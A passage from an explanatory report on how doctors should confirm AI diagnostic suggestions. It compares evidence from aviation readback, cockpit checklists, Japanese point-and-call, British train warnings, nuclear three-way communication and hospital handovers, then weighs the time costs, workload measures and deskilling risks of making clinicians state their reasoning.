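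With only six physicians in the group without AI, the difference could be due to chance. The study was about treatment, and the case had no agreed correct answer, so it can't show that the physicians who gave diuretics made a better choice. But it suggests that software can influence a doctor without recommending anything. A question about recent surgery might make her think of a clot almost as effectively as the words "consider pulmonary embolism", and a badly chosen question might mislead her just as easily.

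Sivaraman and colleagues also argue that AI answers tend to be most accurate on straightforward cases, where experts need them least. The physicians wanted support on complex cases, where information that advances their thinking may help more than an answer they don't trust. This is a reasonable argument for critiques and questions, though it will weaken as models get better at complex cases.

### Does the form of an answer matter?

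If the system does give an answer, the format of that answer may affect whether doctors catch mistakes in it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 written cases with scans. One group worked alone, and the other three each saw GPT-4's advice in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

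Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Accuracy was 5.0 points higher with the single diagnosis and 2.5 points higher with the list, but neither gain was statistically significant. When GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list followed it 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. Those who saw the single diagnosis followed it 25% to 31% of the time, and those who saw the step-by-step reasoning followed it 30% of the time.

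Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists spot errors, but their figures give this only limited support. Radiologists rejected wrong advice about as often when they saw only a diagnosis, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have helped much. And when GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis by faulty reasoning, they accepted it 94% of the time, slightly more often than when the reasoning was sound, so they may not have been checking the steps very closely.

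Some of the step-by-step format's advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step, but its top choice was right in only 65% when it produced a list. In the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step group scored 94% and the list group 96%. A statistical adjustment for GPT-4's accuracy still favoured the step-by-step format, so it remains unclear whether the format itself helped.

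The result for lists is a reason to be cautious about any design that shows the doctor several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth because it looks complete. This need not contradict the diuretics result, since a suggestion can widen a doctor's thinking if it adds something she had missed and narrow it if it appears to cover everything. A critique that names only the missing clot is less likely to look complete.

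All of Spitzer's formats gave radiologists an answer, so the experiment can't show whether a critique would have done better. In Everett's trial, the physicians who committed to a diagnosis first received comments on it, but they also received the AI's full list, so the trial tested critique and answer together. A fairer comparison would include cases in which the AI was wrong and have every doctor write a diagnosis first, then show some of them the AI's whole answer and others only the points on which it disagreed.

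## What do aviation, rail and nuclear power show?

Pilots, train drivers and nuclear plant operators have to repeat instructions, point at signals and check each other's work. These routines catch many slips when somebody compares the response with the original instruction or signal and objects if the response is wrong. Without that comparison, people can learn to give the expected response without looking. We can learn little from these routines about accuracy in diagnosis, because the doctor has no known right answer to compare her words with.

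### Repeating an instruction by radio

When an air traffic controller tells a pilot to turn to heading 310, the pilot repeats "heading three one zero". This is called a readback, and it is meant to catch instructions that the pilot has misheard or misremembered. The controller listens for a mismatch and corrects any she notices. According to AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes*, US controllers' rulebook requires them to check each readback, while the wording for pilots is closer to a recommendation.

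A pilot can also answer only "roger", which is aviation's version of passive confirmation. The controller then knows that the pilot heard something, but not what. Cardosi (1993), in *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, points out that this answer removes the controller's chance to catch a mistake, though pilots often need it when the radio is very busy.

Cardosi measured how well readback works by analysing recorded radio calls between controllers and the pilots of aircraft cruising between airports. Cardosi, Brett and Han (1996), in *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, did the same for aircraft arriving at and leaving airports. Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, did so for cruising aircraft around Kansas City.

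| Recordings | Instructions | Wrong readbacks | Wrong readbacks that controllers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising aircraft (Cardosi) | 3,576 | 27 | 3 (11%) |
| Arrivals and departures (Cardosi and colleagues) | 9,409 | 81 | 32 (40%) |
| Kansas City (Lennertz and colleagues) | 1,169 | 9 | 2 (22%) |

In all three sets, pilots made mistakes reading back fewer than one in 100 instructions. Controllers caught 80 of the 117 errors, or about two thirds. The 11% and 22% are rough because the first is based on three missed errors and the second on two.

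Other researchers report much higher rates, partly because they count differently. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) classed about 71% of pilots' responses as faulty, but most of these only left something out. About 4% contained a substituted or transposed item. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) cites a study in which pilots made errors in 6% of readbacks and controllers missed 92% of those errors, and notes that the study's method may explain the difference. A hospital would likewise report a higher error rate if it counted incomplete differentials as errors.

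Controllers also missed some kinds of error more often than others. In the recordings of arrivals and departures, they missed 21% of wrong altitudes and 24% of wrong radio frequencies, but 55% of wrong headings. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that controllers may notice wrong altitudes and frequencies more easily because they assign the same ones repeatedly. They also describe how expectation can mislead both pilots and controllers. One controller asked for a heading of 310 and a speed of 210, the pilot read back a heading of 210 and a speed of 310, and the controller didn't notice the swap.

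### How often a missed error matters

Missed readback errors rarely lead to accidents. Chen and colleagues estimate that only one in 163,000 leads to a runway incursion, an aircraft on a runway without permission. Their figures imply that about 500 US control towers work around the clock on two frequencies each, with one readback error per hour on each frequency. If many towers close at night, the same number of incursions came from fewer errors, so the true risk per error is higher, but probably still very small. A missed error can be harmless because pilots sometimes misspeak and then do the right thing, and because the controller continues to watch the aircraft.

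In *SCOPE*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a much bleaker picture. Their abstract links faulty readbacks to about 80% of aviation incidents, but in the introduction they attribute that figure to miscommunication in general, as either a cause or a circumstance. Airlines are unlikely to run a trial without readbacks, so nobody knows how many accidents readbacks prevent.

Software can now check readbacks too. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) describes a system that detected 81% of readback errors in real recordings from Icelandic-controlled airspace. Deng and colleagues' system, built on a language model, classified readbacks with 91% accuracy on partly artificial data. Few readbacks are wrong, so most alerts could be false even at that accuracy, as with warnings of a rare disease.

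The software also has to flag only the differences that matter. Chen and colleagues examined 150 exchanges between pilots and ground controllers at New York's Kennedy airport. Pilots often repeated the parts of an instruction in a different order or left out a turn that was obvious from the airport's layout, and controllers accepted these differences. The retired controllers who advised on the design liked the idea of briefly delaying an alert in case the controller corrected the pilot without help.

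### Checklists that crews recite

Before take-off, one pilot reads out an item, such as "flaps", and another checks it and answers with its setting. The crew has already set up the aircraft from memory, so this challenge-and-response checklist gives them a second chance to notice a step they forgot. Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews at one US airline from the observer's seat over 72 flights, and report what they saw in *Cockpit Checklists*.

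Some pilots ran the checklist from memory at night instead of turning on a light to read it. Others touched the card but left it in its slot. Pilots often gave the proper answer as soon as they heard the challenge, without checking the control. Some read out several items together and got several answers back at once. Degani and Wiener didn't set out to measure how common these habits were.

In 1988, Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed just after takeoff from Dallas-Fort Worth because the crew had not extended the flaps. The cockpit recorder captured the challenge "flaps" and the reply "fifteen, fifteen, green light". The reply came in less than a second, which left the first officer little time to look. An automatic warning should also have sounded, but a component had failed.

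Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots state the value they see, such as "altimeters 30.10", rather than "checked", which is too easy to say. Asking a doctor to type a reason instead of clicking is much like this. But the Delta first officer did state values, and he gave the ones the flaps should have had. A doctor who often has to answer the prompt "Why pneumonia?" could fall into the same habit and type "fever, patch on X-ray" before she has looked at this patient's X-ray.

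*Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) considers 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five, the crew forgot a critical task and the checklist didn't catch it. Accident records can't show how often checklists work, because a flight on which the checklist catches the mistake usually lands safely and leaves no record.

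Lapses in using checklists and monitoring are common on routine flights. Berman and Dismukes (2010) describe observing 60 flights by three airlines, and the presentation *Flight Path Monitoring* reports between one and 19 deviations from these procedures on each flight. Accidents are still extremely rare. Aircraft have other protections, and most forgotten items don't matter on most days.

### Reading the autopilot's display aloud

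An autopilot can change modes by itself, for example from climbing to level flight, and the new mode appears as a short label on the instrument panel. Many airlines want pilots to read this label aloud so that nobody in the cockpit believes the aircraft is still climbing. Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006), in *Mode Monitoring and Call-Outs*, tracked pilots' eyes in simulated flights and found that the pilots often left out the required callouts.

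Of these practices, the mode callout is probably closest to confirming an AI's diagnosis, since in both cases a person acknowledges something a machine has displayed. If the breathless woman's doctor had to say "pneumonia" aloud, she would at least have read the suggestion. But a pilot can also recognise that the displayed mode is wrong, because he knows the flight plan and his target altitude. The doctor could recognise a wrong suggestion only if she already had her own idea of the diagnosis.

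### Pointing at signals in Japan

Japanese railway workers point at each signal, door or clock they check and call out its state, so that they don't act on it without looking at it properly. The Japan Times (2008) describes the same technique for a valve. The worker looks at the valve, calls "Valve open!", then points at it and calls "OK!"

The newspaper also gives the figures that writers usually quote. In 1994, Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute found that people doing a simple task made 2.38 errors per 100 actions when they took no special precautions and 0.38 when they pointed and called, a reduction of 84%. Pointing alone or calling alone also helped, but less. *Why Japan's Rail Workers Can't Stop Pointing at Things* attributes a reduction of up to 85% to a 1996 study. This is probably the same research, because Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto published the institute's laboratory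 experiments in 1996.

The 84% reduction is impressive, but it comes from a simple laboratory task, and the participants had only just been given the instruction. A driver who has pointed at the same signals every day for ten years may pay them much less attention. *Why Japan's Rail Workers Can't Stop Pointing at Things* claims that even unenthusiastic workers benefit. This is plausible for pointing, because it is hard to point at something without looking roughly towards it, but less plausible for calling, as the Delta recording shows.

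*Human error prevention effect of point and call check* (Shigemori, Sato and colleagues, 2013) describes five later experiments on why the method might work. They tested five possible mechanisms, including that pointing brings the eyes to the object faster and that calling strengthens memory, and the paper reports support for all five. This makes the method more credible, but it doesn't confirm that workers on real railways make 84% fewer errors.

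Pointing and calling does not require anyone to reply, so a mistake is caught only if the worker notices it or a colleague happens to be paying attention. In *Pointing and Calling*, a railway worker recalls a one-minute mistake that could have made a train leave early, but the driver noticed it and waited.

### Cancelling a warning in Britain

Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS) requires much less of the driver. As a train approaches a green signal, a bell rings in the cab. If the signal shows anything else, a horn sounds, and the brakes come on unless the driver presses a button within a few seconds. The system is meant for signals that the driver hasn't seen. It works well if he is asleep or ill, because he won't press the button. But if he presses it, the train continues, even if he hasn't taken in what the signal shows.

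The same horn sounds for a yellow signal, which means caution, and a red one, which means stop. A driver closely following another train may correctly cancel the warnings for several yellow signals in a row, and the next horn may be for a red. An inspector who investigated one British accident thought it entirely possible that the driver had cancelled the warnings without realising it. He added that in other cases, rare but well documented, drivers had cancelled a series of warnings and passed a signal at danger.

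HSE, Britain's safety regulator, investigated a head-on collision that killed five people at Cowden in 1994. One of the trains had passed a red signal, although every signal on the line had AWS. Drivers also have to cancel the AWS horn for some hazards other than signals. In *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, McLeod, Walker and Mills examined whether such additional uses made drivers less reliable.

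A warning that drivers sometimes acknowledge out of habit can still be better than no warning. On the day of the Southall crash in 1997, an earlier driver had switched off a faulty AWS in the cab. The next driver missed the cautionary signals, passed a red one and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The AWS horn might well have made him look up. Britain later added a system that applies the brakes if a train passes a red signal, whatever the driver has acknowledged.

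### Three-way communication and second checkers

Nuclear plants use a stricter form of readback, called three-way communication. The US Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) describes it as follows:

1. The supervisor gives an instruction, such as "Close valve 12."
2. The operator repeats it.
3. The supervisor says that the repetition is correct, and only then does the operator act.

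The third step fixes a weakness in ordinary readback. If a pilot reads back an instruction incorrectly and the controller misses the error, the pilot hears silence, just as after a correct readback. In a nuclear plant, silence means that the exchange is incomplete. The handbook recommends the method but reports no trial that measured how many errors the third step prevents.

Repeating the words also doesn't prove that the receiver has understood them. In a simulation with employees of Japanese railway companies that use different technical terms from one another, people understood more messages correctly when they confirmed the meaning in conversation than when they only repeated what they had heard.

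For equipment, plants use independent verification. One worker sets a valve, and another comes later, alone, to establish its position. This targets a valve left in the wrong position, and it depends on the second worker not relying on the first. Swain and Guttmann (1983), in their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, proposed formulas for what happens when the second worker does rely on the first. If an independent checker would miss an error with probability *p*, then:

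chance of a miss with moderate dependence = (1 + 6*p*) / 7

chance of a miss with high dependence = (1 + *p*) / 2

If *p* is 10%, an independent checker would miss 10 of 100 errors, a moderately dependent one about 23, and a highly dependent one 55. Swain and Guttmann chose the formulas by expert judgement, so these figures illustrate the problem but don't measure it. Nuclear operators can undermine a check in the same way as pilots. Degani and Wiener cite the same handbook's observation that operators performed several steps and then ticked them all off at once.

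Experimental evidence comes from outside nuclear power. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean Back or Lean In?*, asked 42 people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The other half believed a robot had inspected the boards first, and they could see the defects it had marked. Towards the end, the robot missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of these, and those working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups spent about the same time looking, so the second group may have looked less attentively. The experiment was small and the task was simple, but the setup is much like showing a doctor a scan on which an AI has already marked its findings.

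Hospitals have borrowed the practice of having a second person check medicines, but the second check is often not independent. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, observed nurses in a children's hospital give 3,563 doses for which the rules required a double check. For 3,296 of these, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose she had calculated. Only 36 received a fully independent check. Among the 3,563 doses, double-checking was not clearly associated with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). There were too few independent checks to show whether independence would have helped.

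### Restating the case at a handover

I-PASS is a format for handing over patients at the end of a shift, meant to prevent information from being lost or distorted. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor restates the case in her own words, and the outgoing doctor can correct her.

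*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) studied 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals before and after the hospitals introduced the I-PASS handover programme for trainee paediatricians. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, a 23% reduction. Preventable harm fell by 30%, while other harm did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that the patients were simply healthier in the second period. Handovers took about as long as before.

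These are the most encouraging results from any practice that medicine has borrowed, but they don't isolate the effect of restating the case. The hospitals also trained their doctors, observed handovers, gave feedback and improved the written summaries. None of the hospitals served as a control, so other changes over the same months could also have contributed.

For the breathless woman, the outgoing doctor might say "pneumonia, on antibiotics, knee replacement 19 days ago". If the incoming doctor leaves out the operation when she restates the case, her colleague can remind her. But if the outgoing doctor never read the second page of the record, the incoming doctor could accurately restate everything she was told without mentioning the operation. The incoming doctor's best chance of catching the clot would be to ask a question, such as why a patient with pneumonia isn't coughing.

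### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist adapts the aviation model to the operating theatre. The team pauses before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room to confirm details including the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient has had antibiotics. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports results from eight hospitals in eight countries that introduced the checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

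Ontario then introduced surgical checklists across the province. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals before the checklists with a similar number afterwards. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither difference was statistically significant after adjustment.

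The Ontario result doesn't rule out a benefit. The confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, and even a 10% reduction would matter across a province. But the result makes a near-halving of deaths look unlikely in a health system where surgery is already fairly safe. Haynes and colleagues worked with a few hospitals that had chosen to take part, some of them in poor countries with more preventable complications, and helped staff adopt the checklist. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but those reports couldn't show whether teams had stopped to check each item or just recited the list, as some of Degani and Wiener's pilots did.

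### A diagnosis has no original

These practices differ in what people say or do, but most of them compare the response with something that already exists.

| Practice | What the response should match | Who or what can object |
|---|---|---|
| Readback | The controller's instruction | The controller |
| Flight checklist | The required position of the control | The other pilot |
| Mode callout | The label on the display and the flight plan | The other pilot |
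| Pointing and calling | The signal or valve | Usually only the worker |
| AWS button | Nothing | Nothing, once the driver has pressed it |
| Three-way communication | The supervisor's instruction | The supervisor, who must reply |
| I-PASS restatement | The outgoing doctor's account | The outgoing doctor |
| Typed differential | The patient's actual disease, still unknown | A colleague or AI with another opinion |

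A controller can correct a pilot who reads back "heading two one zero" because she knows that she said 310. When the breathless woman's doctor writes "pneumonia", nobody in the hospital yet knows the correct diagnosis. If the doctor only has to repeat the AI's suggestion of pneumonia on a form, she can repeat it perfectly and the patient may still have a clot.

The comparison with aviation is closer for single facts, as when a laboratory telephones a D-dimer result and has the doctor repeat the number.

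Gains of the same size are unlikely for the diagnosis itself. Pilots misread fewer than one instruction in 100, usually because of a slip they can correct within seconds of hearing about it. In the studies that Kwok and colleagues reviewed, doctors initially gave another diagnosis to more than a quarter of emergency patients with a pulmonary embolism. Some of those doctors probably had good reasons at the time, and telling a doctor that a colleague disagrees doesn't settle which of them is right.

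The warning about habit carries over better, because it doesn't depend on the task. Train drivers cancelled horns and pilots recited flap settings out of habit, even though their own lives were at stake. A doctor on her fortieth patient of the day probably won't read every box before she clicks "confirm", and a text field probably wouldn't prevent the habit either. A hospital could watch for this habit by measuring how quickly doctors respond, as investigators did with the Delta recording, and how often they type the same words for different patients.

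The other practice worth borrowing is the controller's reply to the readback. Controllers caught about two thirds of wrong readbacks by comparing them with the instructions they had given. A differential gets no such check if software files it unread. The closest substitute for the controller would be a colleague or an AI that assesses the patient before seeing the doctor's differential and then has to respond to it. Either could point out that the differential leaves out a clot, but unlike the controller, neither would know for certain that the doctor was wrong.

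## What does active confirmation cost, and when is it worth asking for?

Active confirmation can take a few seconds if the doctor retypes a fact, or more than a minute if they write a differential. Whether it is worth the time depends mainly on how many errors it prevents, which trials have estimated only roughly for diagnosis. Hospitals can save time by prompting doctors about only some patients, but any rule for choosing those patients will miss some errors. It is plausible that writing out their reasoning preserves doctors' skill, but there is little direct evidence for this.

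### Six costs

The added time is the easiest burden to measure. In Everett's study, physicians took about a minute longer per case when they committed to an answer first, or 92 seconds longer if we count only those who followed the procedure every time.

Asking clinicians to state their reasoning can increase their mental effort even if it adds little time. Some of that effort is the purpose of the prompt, since a prompt they can answer without thinking is unlikely to change a diagnosis.

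An interruption can make the doctor lose her train of thought, perhaps about another patient. The review *Nexus of Quality Use of Medicines, Pharmacists' Activities, and the Emergency Department* notes that repeated warnings in ordering software interrupt clinicians' work. A prompt probably does less harm when she is finishing a note than when she is calculating a dose.

Extra documentation also takes up other people's time. Every typed differential gives nurses and colleagues another paragraph to scroll past, and an important warning may get lost among routine ones.

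Active confirmation can harm patients by delaying treatment. A ninety-second delay doesn't matter for a sore throat, but the hard stop on warfarin orders delayed treatment for four patients. According to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, US inspectors expect a hospital pharmacist to review nearly every medication order before the patient gets the drug, but they accept exceptions when the patient is critically ill and waiting could do harm. A compulsory differential would need a similar exception.

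Finally, active confirmation can irritate clinicians. The veterinary radiologists disliked committing to an answer first, even though it took them no longer. Irritated doctors may stop using the software and lose its correct advice too.

### Measuring effort

The usual measure of effort is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. It is very widely used: according to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), it appeared in nearly 10% of the papers at CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction, in 2024. People fill it in after a task, rating six things:

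- mental demand
- physical demand
- temporal demand (time pressure)
- performance (how well they think they did, from good to poor)
- effort
- frustration

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) adapts the wording for clinicians using a diagnostic AI. Mental demand includes "connecting patient data", and physical demand includes clicking and scrolling.

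In the original version, people also compare the six scales in pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, and a scale's weight is the number of times they choose it:

workload = sum of (weight × rating) / 15

Suppose a doctor has just written a differential and rates the scales, in the order above, at 70, 10, 60, 30, 60 and 40 out of 100, with weights of 5, 0, 3, 2, 4 and 1. Her weighted workload score is 870/15, or 58. Many researchers skip the weights and take a plain average, which here would be 45.

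Either total can hide the changes a hospital most wants to know about, because a prompt that makes doctors think harder but frustrates them less may leave the total unchanged. Looking at mental demand and frustration separately is more useful, since a good prompt might well raise mental demand.

### An experiment with writers

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) measured workload under different prompts in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. In this non-clinical experiment, 214 people recruited online reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up meeting minutes. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft.

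One group only had to click "Proceed". A second had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan, from a list or in their own words. A third chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. The fourth group did both exercises.

Average workload did not differ significantly among the four groups (p = 0.39). The questionnaire could detect some differences, since participants rated the short warm-up task as significantly less demanding than the others. But with only 45 to 60 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small increase in workload.

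Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance without increasing cognitive load". The claim about overreliance is doubtful. People accepted faulty drafts less often with the assumptions prompt than with the what-if prompt, but neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed".

In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of judging a draft correctly were 55% lower with the assumptions prompt than with no prompt. But this analysis conflicts with the raw scores. It ranks the four groups in the opposite order and shows people doing better on the faulty drafts, where the raw scores show them doing worse. One of the two analyses may have swapped right and wrong answers. If the adjusted analysis did, the prompt lowered the odds of a wrong judgement by 55%, not the odds of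 a right one. The experiment is therefore better evidence about workload than about accuracy.

Participants rated the combined exercise as more helpful than either prompt alone, although it didn't significantly reduce overreliance. In separate interviews, 12 people tried each single prompt and no prompt. Six preferred the assumptions prompt, four preferred the what-if prompt, and one, who preferred no prompt, said that the what-if questions "interrupted my thought process". People can evidently like a prompt that doesn't measurably help them, so hospitals can't rely on satisfaction to tell whether a prompt works.

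### Time per averted error

A simple formula puts the time cost and the benefit together:

time per averted error = seconds added per case × cases per averted error

With a window that made emergency doctors wait before ordering, wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, or one fewer in about 1,667 orders. Green's group estimated that averting one error took 1.5 hours (5,400 seconds), which implies about 3.2 seconds per order. Doctors looked at the window for 4.2 seconds, but it opened once per ordering session, which can include several orders. The figures agree if the average session contained about 1.3 orders.

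Suppose a written differential takes 92 seconds, as in Everett's trial, and averts one error in every 50 cases. Averting one error would then take 4,600 seconds, or about 77 minutes. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend about half an hour a day on differentials and avert an error every two and a half days. That would be well worth the time if the errors were missed clots, but the one-in-50 figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it.

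| Prompt | Seconds added | Cases per averted error | Time per averted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced delay, emergency departments | 3.2 per order | 1,667 | 1.5 hours |
| Retyping details, 2 errors per 1,000 orders | 6.6 | About 1,220 | Just over 2 hours |
| Retyping details, 0.58 errors per 1,000 orders | 6.6 | About 4,200 | Nearly 8 hours |
| Differential, one error in 50 (assumed) | 92 | 50 | 77 minutes |
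| Differential, one error in 500 (assumed) | 92 | 500 | Nearly 13 hours |

The two rows on retyping use the 41% reduction from Adelman's trial and treat each session as a single order. The higher error rate is Salmasian and colleagues' upper estimate for emergency departments, and the lower one comes from Adelman's study of four hospitals. Averting one error takes more than three times as many prompts at the lower rate, for much the same reason that most alerts for a rare disease are false.

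The formula uses the net number of errors averted, and it gives no meaningful result if that number is zero or negative. Everett's trial found no sign that committing first made final answers better, and with a very accurate AI, committing first could add more errors than it prevents. The formula also counts only the clinician's time, so it leaves out the time someone at the registration desk spends taking a patient's photograph.

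Active confirmation can also use up time that the AI saved. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial of mammography screening with 105,934 participants, in which AI support cut the reading workload by 44% while cancers found rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. If radiologists had to write out their reasoning for every mammogram, they would lose some of that saved time on a task where the AI already helps.

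### When the answers wear thin

After a few months of prompts, the breathless woman's doctor may find quicker ways to answer them, such as pasting in the AI's explanation, reusing last week's differential or typing "clinical" as the reason. The form accepts all of these answers, so the hospital's completion rate stays at 100%.

Token entries save time and would probably reduce doctors' complaints, which can make the decline in the prompt's benefit hard to see. Suppose 80% of entries become token entries that take 5 seconds and prevent no errors, while the other 20% still take 92 seconds and work as well as before. The average entry now takes about 22 seconds, and the prompt averts one error in 250 cases instead of one in 50. The time per averted error rises only from 77 minutes to 93, so the prompt still looks fairly efficient even though it prevents only a fifth as many errors.

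The trials provide little evidence of how quickly this happens. In Ghosh's experiment, people who had to examine one step of the plan examined more than one on average, but the session lasted about an hour and they could earn a bonus for good feedback. Everett's physicians also worked for only an hour. Meeker's trial lasted 18 months, but its main result was the rate of inappropriate prescribing, which doesn't show whether the typed reasons got worse.

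The enforced delay kept most of its effect for two years. This is encouraging, but typed reasons may not hold up as well, because doctors can copy them from earlier cases and the delay required no typing. In Nairobi, the clinicians who left the most red alerts unresolved improved at first and then slipped back.

Counting repeated wording would reveal some of the same decline in typed entries, but it would miss sentences that are original but have no substance. Somebody would also have to read a sample, preferably without knowing which month each entry came from.

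### Asking about some patients only

Prompts take less time per averted error if the software shows them only in the cases where errors are most likely. In the example of one averted error in 50 cases, suppose a rule selects a tenth of patients and they account for half of the preventable errors. The prompt then averts one error in every ten cases where it appears, which takes about 15 minutes per averted error, but the other half of the preventable errors still occur.

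One rule is to ask for reasons only when the doctor and the AI disagree. In Fogliato's study, veterinary radiologists committed to their own assessment before seeing the AI's, and afterward still disagreed with the AI on 11% of findings. Asking only about those findings would have spared them nearly nine tenths of the prompts.

This rule misses errors that the doctor and the AI share. Suppose doctors miss 20 clots, and an AI whose errors are independent of theirs misses a fifth of all clots. The two would disagree about 16 of the 20 patients, but both would diagnose pneumonia in the other four, so no prompt would appear. In practice they probably share more errors than this, because a hazy patch on an X-ray can mislead them both.

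The rule is weaker still if the doctor sees the AI's answer first. If she adopts the AI's mistake, she no longer disagrees with it, so she isn't asked for her reasons. The rule therefore works best when the doctor and the AI record their answers independently. But she then still has to enter a diagnosis for every patient, and saves only the time it takes to write her reasons.

A second rule is to ask clinicians for their reasoning whenever a missed diagnosis would cause serious harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an estimate by Newman-Toker and colleagues that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year in the United States, and that fifteen conditions account for more than half of these deaths and disabilities. Asking about a short list of diseases could therefore address much of the harm, including cases where the doctor and the AI agree on the wrong answer.

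However, the software has to identify patients who might have one of these diseases. Breathlessness and chest pain are common, so a broad rule would produce many prompts, while a narrow one might miss a patient whose operation is on the second page of her record. A delay is also most dangerous for the sickest of these patients.

The software could also ask for reasons when the model is uncertain. The nearest evidence is Qazi's trial of a coloured confidence light, but that cue was passive, so the trial doesn't show that a prompt for reasons would help. Asking only when the model is uncertain also misses its confident mistakes, which are probably the ones doctors most need help with. A model's confidence can also become less accurate as a hospital's patients change, without anyone at the bedside noticing.

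Random sampling prevents the fewest errors, since asking about 5% of patients can prevent only about 5% of the errors that asking about everyone would. But it is useful for measurement, because the sample includes errors that the doctor and AI share, and following up those patients would show how often such errors occur. At 92 seconds each, prompts for a random 5% of patients would add less than 5 seconds per patient, averaged over all patients.

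These rules work better together, because selecting cases by disagreement and by seriousness catches different errors, and a random sample can show what both have missed. None of the trials described here compared the rules, so a hospital would have to test its own combination.

### Speaking instead of typing

Doctors could also dictate their reasoning. People typically speak at about 150 words a minute and type at about 40, so a 60-word differential would take 24 seconds to say and 90 to type. Dictation would save less time than this suggests, because doctors in Everett's trial presumably spent some of the 92 seconds thinking, and a doctor has to check a transcript for mistakes.

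With dictation, the doctor decides what to record. Before the AI's answer appears, she might say, "Probably pneumonia, but the patient's had surgery, so I want to rule out a clot." An ambient scribe, which listens to the whole consultation and drafts a note, takes even less effort. But it can capture only what she says, and many doctors won't list frightening possibilities in front of a patient who may have none of them.

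The scribe might also fill in missing reasoning itself. If it writes "pulmonary embolism considered and thought unlikely" and the doctor signs the note, the record contains a reason she may never have thought of, and her confirmation is passive again. To avoid this, the software could leave the reasoning section blank unless the doctor has stated her reasoning.

### Does stating one's reasoning preserve skill?

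Another argument for active confirmation is that doctors who keep working out their own diagnoses will keep the ability to do so. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that in a 2026 survey of US healthcare workers, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were concerned about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced an AI for spotting polyps in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced the AI to 22.4% in the three months after.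 After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%).

The study has serious weaknesses, several of which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that the heavier workload could explain the fall, since colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from earlier ones, and busier doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test this explanation.

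Detection also fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been unusually high by chance. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. This kind of AI usually raises detection in trials, so something else may have lowered it for everyone. But the result could also be explained by doctors having become less attentive.

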